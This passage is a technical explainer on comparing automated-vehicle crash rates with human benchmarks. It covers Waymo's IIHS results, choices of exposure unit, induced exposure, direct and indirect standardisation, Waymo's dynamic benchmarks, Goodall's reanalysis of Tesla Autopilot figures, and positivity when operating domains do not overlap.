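For each of these crashes, the researchers read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no costly sensors or company name on its side. They considered what people would report rather than what the law requires because the human records also lack crashes that people should have reported but didn't. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the injury usually didn't. Whether a tow counted depended on the probable reason for it. Two of the three researchers had to agree on the final coding, and they discussed the cases on which they could not.

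The researchers counted the 80 crashes they judged reportable and the 79 they judged possibly reportable, which gives the 159 crashes behind the 22% figure. These include the 64 driverless Waymo crashes. None of Waymo's driverless miles were on freeways, so the researchers removed freeways from the human figures too. They avoided the unit error by counting human drivers' involvements in crashes rather than crashes.

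| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

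The overall reduction of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars also had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers coded the crashes. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, they were confident about only 25 and marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had in the cleaned data would put Waymo 83% above the human rate, though that is not a fair comparison. For Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, far more than disagreements over borderline cases could plausibly explain.

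Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the companies' reports. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they had dismissed. It is reassuring that the shares fall in that order. They also infer that their method overcounts the automated cars' crashes, which is harder to accept because 16% of the dismissed group is about 92 crashes, more than the 70 or so counted crashes with no sign of police involvement. Police may have attended some of the 92 only because a robotaxi was involved. But even if 16% of Waymo's dismissed driverless crashes belonged in the count, Waymo would have about 113 crashes, and its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

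The differences between cities are less certain than the overall result. Arizona's low reporting threshold brings more minor human crashes into the Phoenix figure, which makes Waymo look better there. California's incomplete records may make Waymo look worse in San Francisco, where more than half of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo's injury crash rate was about three-quarters lower than the human rate in San Francisco and four-fifths lower in Phoenix, but those results are based on only five and seven Waymo crashes, respectively.

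The San Francisco benchmark also covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the wider area was 2.55 in 2022. Scanlon and colleagues calculated 5.86 for passenger vehicles on surface streets in San Francisco County that year. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than the county figure, which is roughly its result in Phoenix.

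Injury counts are also biased because some cars are empty and have no one inside to hurt. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Of those 31 crashes, 25 were damage-only, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. A city may fairly count the injuries that empty cars prevent as a benefit, but a passenger who wants to know the risk of riding in the car should not.

### Miles, hours, trips and encounters

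After matching the events, the analyst must choose a unit of exposure to divide them by. Scanlon and colleagues, in their paper on scientific consensus, borrow a test from actuaries, who set insurance prices. The unit should be proportional to expected losses, objective, and inexpensive to measure. Continuity with past practice matters less. No unit of driving meets all these criteria well.

Dividing by miles assumes that each mile offers about the same opportunity to crash. Dividing by hours assumes this of each hour. The two are linked by speed:

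crashes per hour = crashes per mile × miles per hour

Suppose a system has 3 crashes per million miles on city streets, where it averages 15 mph, and 1 per million miles on freeways, where it averages 60 mph. Per million hours, it has 3 × 15 = 45 crashes on city streets and 1 × 60 = 60 on freeways. Its crash rate on city streets is therefore three times its freeway rate when measured per mile, but a quarter lower when measured per hour.

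The per-mile and per-hour rates are both correct, and which one to use depends on the decision being made. A passenger with six miles to travel should use the per-mile rate. On the streets, the trip takes 24 minutes and the chance of a crash is 18 in a million. On the freeway, it takes 6 minutes and the chance is 6 in a million. The freeway's hourly rate is higher, but the passenger spends only a quarter as long there. Someone setting the length of a safety driver's shift has a reason to use the hourly rate, since the shift has a fixed length whatever the distance covered.

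Mileage has a particular weakness as a measure of a taxi's exposure, because it leaves out time spent stationary, when other drivers can still run into the car. Waymo's car was stopped in 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. A taxi that waits at the kerb for passengers may be stationary for more of the day than a commuter's car, and the extra crashes are included in a rate per mile as if they had happened while driving.

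Trips are the natural unit for the person travelling, but using them assumes that trips are similar in length and that nothing important happens between them. If a robotaxi has 1 crash per million miles and drives 5 miles empty for every 5-mile ride, it has 10 crashes per million rides. A private car with 1.5 crashes per million miles that makes the same 5-mile trips with no empty driving has 7.5 crashes per million trips. The robotaxi therefore has a third fewer crashes per mile but a third more per trip. Teoh and colleagues raise the same concern about cities, where the traffic robotaxis add could reduce or even reverse their safety benefit.

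An analyst can also divide crashes by encounters, such as cyclists passed or left turns made across oncoming traffic. This comes closest to counting opportunities for a particular kind of crash. If two cars each hit one cyclist per million miles, but one passes 1,000 cyclists in that distance and the other passes 10,000, the first is ten times as likely to hit any given cyclist it passes. However, someone has to define an encounter and record it for both groups. A robotaxi's sensors could count cyclists, but no government collects such figures for human drivers. Encounter rates also don't capture the benefit of choosing a safer route. A car that goes around the block to avoid a dangerous turn has fewer crashes and fewer encounters, so its rate per encounter may not improve.

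Almost everyone measures exposure in miles, mainly because governments publish mileage for human drivers by place and type of road. The Waymo researchers catalogued nearly 20 benchmarking studies of automated driving published over a decade, and all used miles. The government figures are estimates, however. In the IIHS data, the number of Phoenix drivers involved in crashes fell by about 1% between 2023 and 2024, but their crash rate per mile rose by 22% because the official mileage for the area dropped by nearly a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. They used the published figures after checking that the problem did not materially affect their conclusions.

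### Records with no denominator

The Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage, hours or fleet size, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it alone. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes and Cruise's had 41. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, while Waymo kept expanding. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these counts which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

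Shares of crashes can be calculated without mileage, but they are hard to interpret. About 35% of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, against 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes could have been worse, but Waymo could equally have had more minor crashes or recorded them more thoroughly, since each additional minor crash lowers the share. Similarly, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes, but nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars drive worse at night without knowing how many of their miles were at night.

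Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. NHTSA declined in May 2026 to add mileage to the order, saying it would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency can ask a company for mileage when it investigates a crash. That may be enough for finding defects, but researchers still depend on what companies choose to publish.

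For some earlier safety technologies, researchers managed without mileage by using *induced exposure*. They picked a type of crash that the technology should not affect and used the number of those crashes as a stand-in for distance driven. One study of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists used crashes in which another vehicle had hit the car from behind. In an invented example, cars with the technology have 30 pedestrian crashes and 100 such rear impacts, while cars without it have 60 and 100. The equal numbers of rear impacts suggest equal driving, so the estimated relative rate is

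(30 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 0.5

The technology appears to halve pedestrian crashes, and nobody had to know how far any of the cars went.

The method needs at least one type of crash that the technology does not affect. An automated driving system controls all of the steering, braking and speed, so it can affect every type, including rear impacts, which depend partly on how smoothly the car in front slows down. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although that estimate rests on 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference. Estimating Waymo's mileage from these rear impacts would give about 30 million miles instead of the actual 50 million, and its overall reduction in crashes would appear to be 47% instead of 68%.

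The same error could make a badly driven car look safer than it is. If a system braked so abruptly that other drivers hit it from behind twice as often, an analyst using induced exposure would estimate its mileage at twice the real figure and so halve its rate for every other type of crash. Scanlon and colleagues consider the method probably unsuitable for automated driving and note that nobody has yet shown it to work there.

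### Monitoring and evaluation

The federal order's gaps make more sense given its purpose. NHTSA calls it an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and says it was not built for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. A warning system should be fast and accept some false alarms, so companies have to report allegations before anyone has verified them. A single event can also reveal a serious problem without a crash rate. For example, Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

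Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often treat the output of such systems as if it came from a comparative test. Their second example is from California, where companies testing automated cars had to report each time the automation gave up control or the test driver took it, which is called a "disengagement". The state published these reports as records of each company's testing, and companies tested on different routes in different ways. A company might have had few disengagements because its cars drove well or because it kept them on easy roads.

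Comparing systems requires a complete count of the same events for each system and a measure of how often those events could have happened. Lin and colleagues treat exposure as part of the question, not as a later correction. They also point out that the company running a system usually has the best exposure data and an interest in the result. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its Waymo rates depend on mileage that Waymo chose to release.

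IIHS president David Harkey said the present system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a separate NHTSA proposal to identify metrics for predicting and tracking the safety outcomes of automated driving systems. To compare companies on those outcomes, NHTSA would need mileage data, which it has so far declined to collect.

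## Reweighting records to a common mix of conditions

Comparing two fleets by their overall crash rates can rank them in the wrong order, even when both count the same kind of crash over the same kind of mile. This can happen if, for example, fleet A drives mostly on city streets and fleet B mostly on freeways.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Street miles | 90 million | 20 million |
| Street crashes | 180 | 50 |
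| Street crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Freeway miles | 10 million | 80 million |
| Freeway crashes | 8 | 80 |
| Freeway crashes per million miles | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All crashes per million miles | 1.88 | 1.30 |

B's overall crash rate is 31% lower than A's, yet B crashes 25% more often than A on both streets and freeways. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Both overall rates are correct, but A's is higher because A drove 90% of its miles on streets, where both fleets crash two and a half times as often as on freeways.

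### Direct standardisation

To remove the effect of the mix, an analyst can calculate each fleet's like-for-like risk, L(A) = Σ mₛ × rₛ(A). Epidemiologists call this method *direct standardisation* and have long used it to compare death rates in populations of different ages. With half the miles on each type of road, the fleets' rates are

L(A) = 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.40

L(B) = 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.75

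B's rate is now 25% higher than A's. Any other common mix would give the same result, because B's rate is 25% higher on each type of road.

Real systems seldom differ by the same proportion in every stratum. Suppose B had only 48 freeway crashes instead of 80, so that its freeway rate was 0.6, a quarter below A's. A would still have the lower overall rate at an equal mix of street and freeway miles (1.40 against 1.55), but B would have the lower rate if four-fifths of the miles were on freeways (0.98 against 1.04). The overall rates are equal when streets make up two-sevenths of the miles. An analyst who chooses the mix after seeing the results can therefore choose which fleet has the lower rate, so the analyst should fix the mix in advance. If nobody has a particular use in mind, it is better to publish the rate for each stratum and let readers apply their own mix.

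*Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics* describes an early textbook in which Woods and Russell illustrated this kind of reweighting with deaths among railwaymen and clergymen from 1900 to 1902. They warned that the choice of standard population mattered, but added that only a bizarre choice would cause serious bias in practice. That reassurance is weaker for driving systems, whose mixes of conditions can be far more lopsided than the ages of two populations.

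A directly standardised rate can also depend heavily on a stratum where a fleet has hardly driven. *Comparison of Suicide Rates Among US Veteran and Nonveteran Populations* gives an extreme example. Young women are rare among veterans but common in the American population used for the weights, so one more suicide by a female veteran under 34 would have moved the adjusted result as much as 50 more among male veterans over 75.

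Fleet A has the same problem if the common mix is 80% freeway. One more freeway crash would raise its standardised rate by 0.8 ÷ 10, or 0.08 per million miles, while one more street crash would raise it by only 0.2 ÷ 90, or about 0.002. One freeway crash would therefore count as much as 36 street crashes, so chance variation in the number of crashes over those 10 million freeway miles could determine the result of the comparison.

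### Indirect standardisation

Direct standardisation needs a reliable crash rate for each fleet in every stratum, but a fleet with few crashes doesn't have enough data to estimate these rates. The usual alternative is *indirect standardisation*, which applies rates from a larger group to the fleet's own mix of conditions.

Hospitals use this method to judge whether they have more deaths than expected for their mix of patients. In an example from *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, national data suggest that 3% of men aged 60 to 64 who enter hospital with pneumonia will die there. A hospital that admits 200 such men would expect 6 deaths among them. Analysts repeat this for every group of patients, add up the expected deaths and compare the total with the actual number.

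For a fleet that drives Mₛ million miles in stratum s, where human drivers have hₛ crashes per million miles, the calculation is

expected crashes = Σ Mₛ × hₛ

standardised ratio = actual crashes ÷ expected crashes

A ratio of 0.4 means that the fleet had 60% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles in the same conditions, as far as the strata capture those conditions. To calculate the ratio, the analyst needs the fleet's mileage in each stratum but only its total number of crashes. Researchers who compare hospital infection rates choose the indirect method for a similar reason. *Discussion of residual confounding with indirect standardization* explains that they observe too few infections to use the direct method.

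*Indirect standardization* (Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang, 2026) argues that the direct and indirect methods are mathematically identical and that their traditional names are misleading. Both take a weighted average of the rates in the strata. The direct method takes its weights from one mix of conditions applied to every fleet, while the indirect method takes them from each fleet's own mix, so two fleets' indirectly standardised ratios usually use different weights.

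### Waymo's dynamic benchmark

Waymo uses the indirect method to set the human crash rate for its public safety figures. Earlier researchers had compared its cars with human drivers in the same county. But Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, found that Waymo's miles were concentrated in commercial areas and on routes between dense districts, while people did more of their driving in residential areas.

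The researchers, all Waymo employees, divided three counties into map cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres, using a grid system from Google. They counted the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes on surface streets in each cell in 2022. To estimate how far people drove in each cell, they multiplied the length of each road by its daily traffic in government records, and split any road that crossed a boundary between the cells it ran through. Finally, they weighted each cell's human crash rate by the number of driverless miles Waymo had driven there:

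dynamic benchmark = Σ Mₛ(W) × hₛ ÷ Σ Mₛ(W)

Here Mₛ(W) is Waymo's mileage in cell s. The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their driving across the county as Waymo does.

The adjustment raises the human rate in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles, an increase of 38%. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, it raises the rate from 4.31 to 4.91. The size of the adjustment also depends on crash severity.

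| Human crash rate after adjustment, as a multiple of the county rate | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Crashes with any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Crashes with a death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The multipliers for deaths are the least certain, and in all three counties they are compatible with no adjustment at all.

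An adjustment of this size noticeably changes Waymo's results. Waymo's San Francisco rate in the IIHS study is 73% below the county's human rate and 81% below the dynamic benchmark. The comparison is rough because the IIHS study covered a longer period than Chen and colleagues did.

The method is sound, though readers have reason to be wary of a human benchmark that Waymo's own staff calculated, since a higher one makes Waymo look better. The method does not always favour the company; in Los Angeles it leaves the benchmark for serious crashes almost unchanged. Waymo also publishes its mileage for each cell beside the human crashes and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or try a different one.

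The human mileage is probably the weakest part of the analysis. Chen and colleagues had no traffic counts for individual local streets, but their data includes crashes on those streets. A cell where local streets carry an unusually large share of the traffic would therefore get too little mileage, which makes its crash rate too high. Police also record some crash locations imprecisely, which is one reason the researchers did not use smaller cells.

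The cells are already far too small for direct standardisation of Waymo's own record. San Francisco covers about 121 square kilometres, or roughly 95 cells. Waymo's published rate and mileage imply about 55 injury crashes in the whole Bay Area through June 2026, so most cells would have none or one.

Waymo added the adjustment to its public figures in November 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Anyone who compares Waymo's percentages from before and after that date could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in the driving.

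### Adjusting for the hour as well as the place

Waymo's cars also drive at different times from human drivers. In San Francisco, they drove 40.5% of their miles between 6:30 in the evening and 3 in the morning, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. They drove 9.0% of their miles during the morning commute, when human drivers drove 14.9% of theirs and had the fewest police-reported crashes per mile. Weighting human crash rates to match the hours Waymo drives raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. The benchmark for fatal crashes fell by 2%, with wide uncertainty.

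Chen and colleagues made this adjustment separately because the traffic counts for individual roads were annual averages. Multiplying the two adjustments would give 1.38 × 1.07, or about 1.48, for police-reported crashes in San Francisco. This assumes that people's driving and crashes follow the same daily pattern in every neighbourhood, but a nightlife district probably has more of both after midnight than a residential one.

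Two years later, Waymo researchers got around the problem by buying or otherwise obtaining hourly traffic data from the company Inrix.

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues matched human crash rates to 127 million Waymo miles by place, hour and day of the week together. The matched human rates were 1.41 to 1.71 times those of the overall population, depending on crash type. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the matched benchmark. Dividing out the multiplier suggests a reduction of 69% to 75% against the unmatched benchmark. Reweighting therefore accounts for a noticeable part of Waymo's published advantage, but not most of it.

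### When a fleet moves to harder streets

A multiplier applies to one fleet over one period, and it changes when the fleet's territory changes. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in and around the Sunset, a southwestern neighbourhood where people crash less often than in the rest of the city. The multiplier was then below 1, so the county average would have been too lenient a benchmark. Waymo later expanded into the busy northeast, where it soon drove much of its mileage. By June 2024, after 5.9 million miles, the multiplier had settled well above 1.

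The same thing happened in Arizona. Waymo's older fleet of Chrysler Pacificas drove about 909,000 driverless miles, all in the suburb of Chandler, and had a multiplier of 1.01 for police-reported crashes. The Jaguars that followed also served downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale, and had a multiplier of 1.14. The difference between the two fleets' raw crash rates would partly reflect where they drove.

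These shifts can hide progress or make it appear where there is none. If a fleet moved from the Pacificas' territory to the Jaguars', and the new streets raised its crash rate by the same proportion as they raise human drivers', its rate would rise by about 13% without any change in its driving. A critic looking only at the raw rate would conclude that the software had got worse. A fleet that moved to quiet suburbs could report a falling crash rate even if its software updates made its driving worse.

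### Human crash rates by road and city

Reweighting changes a comparison only when crash rates differ between strata, so an analyst needs to know which conditions affect crash rates most. For human drivers, crash rates differ greatly by road type. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated crash rates for five American urban areas from 2023 records. Injury crashes were between 1.7 and 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways. For fatal crashes, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 5.3.

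A benchmark that combines all roads favours freeway fleets. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 2 on streets, and drive half their miles on each, for an overall rate of 1.5. Compared with that rate, a fleet that drives exactly as well as people would look 33% safer than people if it drove only on freeways, and 33% more dangerous if it drove only on streets.

Freeway crash rates also differ between cities. Drivers in Atlanta had 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles, against 0.7 in Phoenix. Differences in reporting may explain some of this gap, but crashes that set off an airbag, which every state defines the same way, were also 2.9 times as frequent in Atlanta, and fatal crashes were about three times as frequent. A fleet in Phoenix could therefore match the fatal freeway crash rate of Atlanta's human drivers and still have about three times the rate of Phoenix's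 human drivers.

In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to the 50 most populous urban areas. Fatal crash rates in Memphis and Boston differed by a factor of 8.4 on surface streets and 7.5 across all roads. Surface streets had 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways on average, and weekend nights had 6.2 times the rate of weekday daytimes.

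According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the national average overstates the risk on Boston's surface streets by a factor of three and understates the risk in Memphis by about as much. A robotaxi that was only as safe as the average Boston driver would look two-thirds safer than the national average. A robotaxi in Memphis with half the local fatal crash rate would look 50% more dangerous than the national average, even though it would save lives by replacing local drivers.

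The right weights also depend on the severity of the crashes being studied. In the five areas, front-to-rear collisions made up 45% to 53% of police-reported freeway crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Pedestrian crashes made up 1% or less of the police-reported crashes and 9% to 21% of the fatal ones. A multiplier for minor crashes may therefore be badly wrong for fatal ones, so an analyst should calculate a separate multiplier for each level of severity.

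### Goodall's adjustment of Tesla's figures

Companies often publish an overall crash rate without breaking it down by stratum. An analyst can adjust such a rate only by taking the missing numbers from other sources. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, did this for Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. In Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, Autopilot's crash rate averaged 43% below that of Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

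Drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated those roads as freeways. He took the ratio of the crash rate on other roads to the rate on freeways, 2.01, from the recorded-driving study behind his "model driver" estimate.

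Let R be the overall crash rate, p the share of miles on freeways, f the freeway crash rate and k the ratio between the rates on other roads and on freeways. Then

R = p × f + (1 − p) × k × f

f = R ÷ (p + (1 − p) × k)

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With 93% of its miles on freeways (p = 0.93) and a crash rate 2.01 times as high on other roads (k = 2.01), its freeway rate comes to 22.3. Goodall recalculated each overall rate for a mix with 28% of miles on freeways, as in the recorded-driving study. Autopilot's rate rose to 38.6, while the manual rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.5 because manual drivers already had nearly that mix. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter fell from 51% to 22%.

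Across all 11 quarters, Autopilot's average advantage over manual driving fell from 43% to 10% after the adjustment, so most of the apparent benefit had come from the choice of roads. In two quarters of 2019, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual one.

The remaining 10% advantage depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. If people crashed only 1.5 times as often on other roads as on freeways, Autopilot's average advantage would be about 26%. At a ratio of about 2.3 the advantage would disappear, and at 2.5 Autopilot would be about 5% worse. Scanlon and colleagues found ratios of 1.7 to 2.8 for injury crashes, which fall on both sides of 2.3.

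The adjustment also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, while Goodall's ratio covers severe and police-reportable crashes in general. In his data, airbag crashes were slightly more frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26), and using that ratio would leave Autopilot with an advantage of about 47%. However, the study covered only about 35 million miles, so those rates are based on roughly nine crashes. The much larger police records show that airbag crashes are more frequent on surface streets in all five urban areas, which makes Goodall's ratio of 2.01 more believable than the one from his airbag data.

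Goodall also assumed that the same ratio applies to Autopilot and to manual driving. Tesla recommended Autopilot for freeways at the time, so Autopilot may have performed worse than human drivers on other roads. His study is strong evidence that the 43% figure was misleading, but it only weakly supports 10% as the true figure.

He adjusted separately for age, because Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70 and included few young drivers. Matching their age distribution to that of American licence holders raised the crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but it has little effect on a comparison between two groups of Tesla owners.

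### Why two "safer than humans" figures are not comparable

Ranking fleets by how far they beat their adjusted human benchmarks can place one system above another that drives equally well, even if every number is exact. Suppose two systems each have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 4 by night, while human drivers have 4 by day and 16 by night. One fleet drives half its miles at night and the other drives a tenth.

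| | Half of miles at night | A tenth of miles at night |
|---|---|---|
| System's crashes per million miles | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Human crashes per million miles, same mix | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Reduction compared with humans | 70% | 58% |

Both systems are 50% better than people by day and 75% better by night. Each overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by the crashes that people would have had by day and by night. For the first fleet, 80% of those crashes would have happened at night, so its result is close to 75%. For the second, only 31% would have, so its result is closer to 50%.

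A worse system can even show a larger reduction in crashes relative to people. If the first fleet crashed 20% more often than the second both by day and by night, its overall rate would be 3.6 crashes per million miles and its reduction 64%, still better than the second fleet's 58%. The raw rates in the table are also misleading, because they make the first fleet look worse when the systems are equally good. Reweighting both fleets' records to the same mix of day and night miles corrects this. With half the miles at night, both systems have 3 crashes per million miles, 70% fewer than people.

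Percentage reductions against separate human benchmarks are comparable if the fleets have the same mix of conditions, or if each system beats people by the same proportion in every stratum. The second condition is unlikely to hold for driving. Darkness makes driving harder for everyone, but human crash rates also rise at night because more people drive tired or drunk. A machine shares the road with those drivers but is never tired or drunk itself, so its advantage is likely to be larger at night. A fleet that drives more at night will therefore probably show a larger percentage reduction, which is fair when measuring how many crashes it prevents but misleading when comparing how well two systems drive.

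Waymo's reported advantage over human drivers depends heavily on each city's human benchmark. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Yet Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta and only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, because the human benchmarks are 6.44 and 2.49 per million miles. Atlanta's benchmark may be higher because its streets are harder for everyone, in which case Waymo drives better there. It may also be higher because people in Atlanta drive worse or the police record more injuries, in which case the cars may be performing equally well in both cities. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

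Shahian and Normand (2008) warn against the same mistake in medicine. A hospital's risk-adjusted result compares it with an average provider treating the same mix of patients, so they advise against using such results to compare two hospitals directly unless the hospitals' patients overlap reasonably well. A small hospital that does well with routine operations may not match a specialist centre on difficult ones.

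Scanlon and colleagues likewise say that analysts must match two automated driving systems on place and time before comparing them. Direct standardisation would require both companies to release crash counts and mileage for the same strata, and each stratum would need enough of both to give a usable rate.

### Differences inside a stratum

Reweighting removes only differences in the conditions used to define the strata. Suppose the strata are map cells, and in one cell people drive a fifth of their miles in heavy rain. They have 16 crashes per million miles in heavy rain and 6 in other weather, which averages to 8. A fleet that drives as well as people but doesn't operate in heavy rain would have 6 crashes per million miles, so it would look 25% safer than the human benchmark even after a perfect adjustment for location.

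At the time of Chen and colleagues' study, Waymo's cars stopped operating when rain, fog or blowing sand exceeded certain thresholds. The researchers could not adjust for this because nobody had measured how far people drove in such weather. They noted that these conditions were uncommon in the cities Waymo then served, so the bias was probably small. It could be larger in a city with long spells of snow.

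Drivers can create subtler differences within a stratum by choosing when to use a supervised system. Goodall notes that drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, both of which carry more risk than staying in a lane. Autopilot and manual driving on the same freeway at the same hour could therefore fall in the same stratum even though Autopilot did the easier part. Tesla counted crashes within five seconds of Autopilot switching off as Autopilot crashes, which would catch some of these cases but miss crashes later in the manoeuvre.

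If an analyst divides the strata more finely, each one contains fewer crashes and its rate becomes less reliable. But Chen and colleagues point out that strata built from larger map cells and longer time periods tend to pull the adjusted benchmark back towards the unadjusted one, because they average away the differences that the adjustment is meant to capture. These hidden differences don't always favour the automated fleet. Within a single cell, for example, a robotaxi may spend more time than other cars on the busiest blocks, because that is where its passengers are.

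When nobody can measure a hidden difference, an analyst can still calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the result. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo would be no safer than human drivers only if humans driving in the same conditions crashed at less than a fifth of the benchmark rate. The adjustments for place and time changed human rates by a factor of 1.7 at most, and mostly in Waymo's favour, so a hidden difference large enough to erase the whole advantage is hard to imagine. Autopilot's adjusted advantage of 10%, by contrast, would disappear if the conditions in which drivers used it were only a tenth safer than those of other driving on the same types of road.

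## Comparing systems whose domains do not overlap

The delivery company in the earlier example drives a tenth of its miles in snow. It cannot reweight the record of a system that has never driven in snow, because that system's crash rate in snow is zero crashes divided by zero miles, which is undefined. Entering zero would give the system a perfect record in snow. Dropping snow and rescaling the other weights would assume that the system's crash rate in snow equals its weighted average rate in the other conditions.

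A little exposure in a stratum may be hardly better than none, because a single crash there can dominate the result. If a fleet has 99.9 million miles on clear roads and 0.1 million in snow, and the results are reweighted to a mix that is one-tenth snow, one snow crash counts as much as 111 clear-road crashes. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* proposes checking for this problem with the effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the fleet's 100 million miles are worth only about 9 million evenly weighted ones.

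### Positivity

Statisticians who study cause and effect have the same difficulty when, for example, doctors never give a drug to pregnant women. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines the missing condition as the assumption that every combination of relevant characteristics in a population has some chance of receiving the action under study. In driving, the action is having a particular system drive a given mile, so positivity holds if each system had some chance of driving in every kind of condition the comparison covers.

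The University of Oxford's *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* also calls positivity "overlap" and gives a stricter version of it. In that version, the chance must stay above a small fixed minimum, because estimates otherwise become too variable. The fleet with 0.1 million snow miles meets the basic condition but would fail the stricter one unless the minimum were tiny.

Zivich and colleagues distinguish two ways for positivity to fail. A stratum can be empty because a rule excludes it, as with widespread snow for Waymo's driverless cars in California, or by chance, as when a small fleet has met no fog. More driving under the same rules will fill the gaps left by chance but not those created by the rules. Human records can also have gaps. Waymo notes that the cities in its safety figures have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark covers snow.

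Without overlap, the analyst needs a model as well as data to identify an effect (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018). The analyst has to either ask a narrower question or assume something about the missing conditions.

### Restricting the claim to the overlap

Comparing the systems only in strata where both have enough exposure requires the fewest assumptions. The analyst still has to match conditions within those strata but doesn't have to guess about the other strata. However, Nethery and colleagues warn that this restriction changes the question, and that the answer may not describe the population policymakers care about.

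Suppose systems A and B overlap only on dry city streets by day, which make up 30% of the delivery company's miles. A finding that A crashes 20% less often than B applies only to that 30%, so the company should see both numbers together. The other 70% is unlikely to resemble the overlap, because it contains the conditions that at least one developer chose to avoid. If A stays out of snow because it drives badly there, restricting the comparison to the overlap hides A's main weakness.

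An analyst also has to decide how many miles a stratum needs to count as overlap. The analyst should set this threshold before seeing the crash rates, because changing it afterward can add or remove an inconvenient stratum.

### Bounding the missing stratum

A company that needs an answer for its whole mix can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose A has 1.5 crashes per million miles on clear roads and no record in snow, while B has 2.0 on clear roads and 5.0 in snow. If x is A's unknown rate in snow, and snow is a tenth of the mix, then

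L(B) = 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.30

L(A) = 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × x = 1.35 + 0.1x

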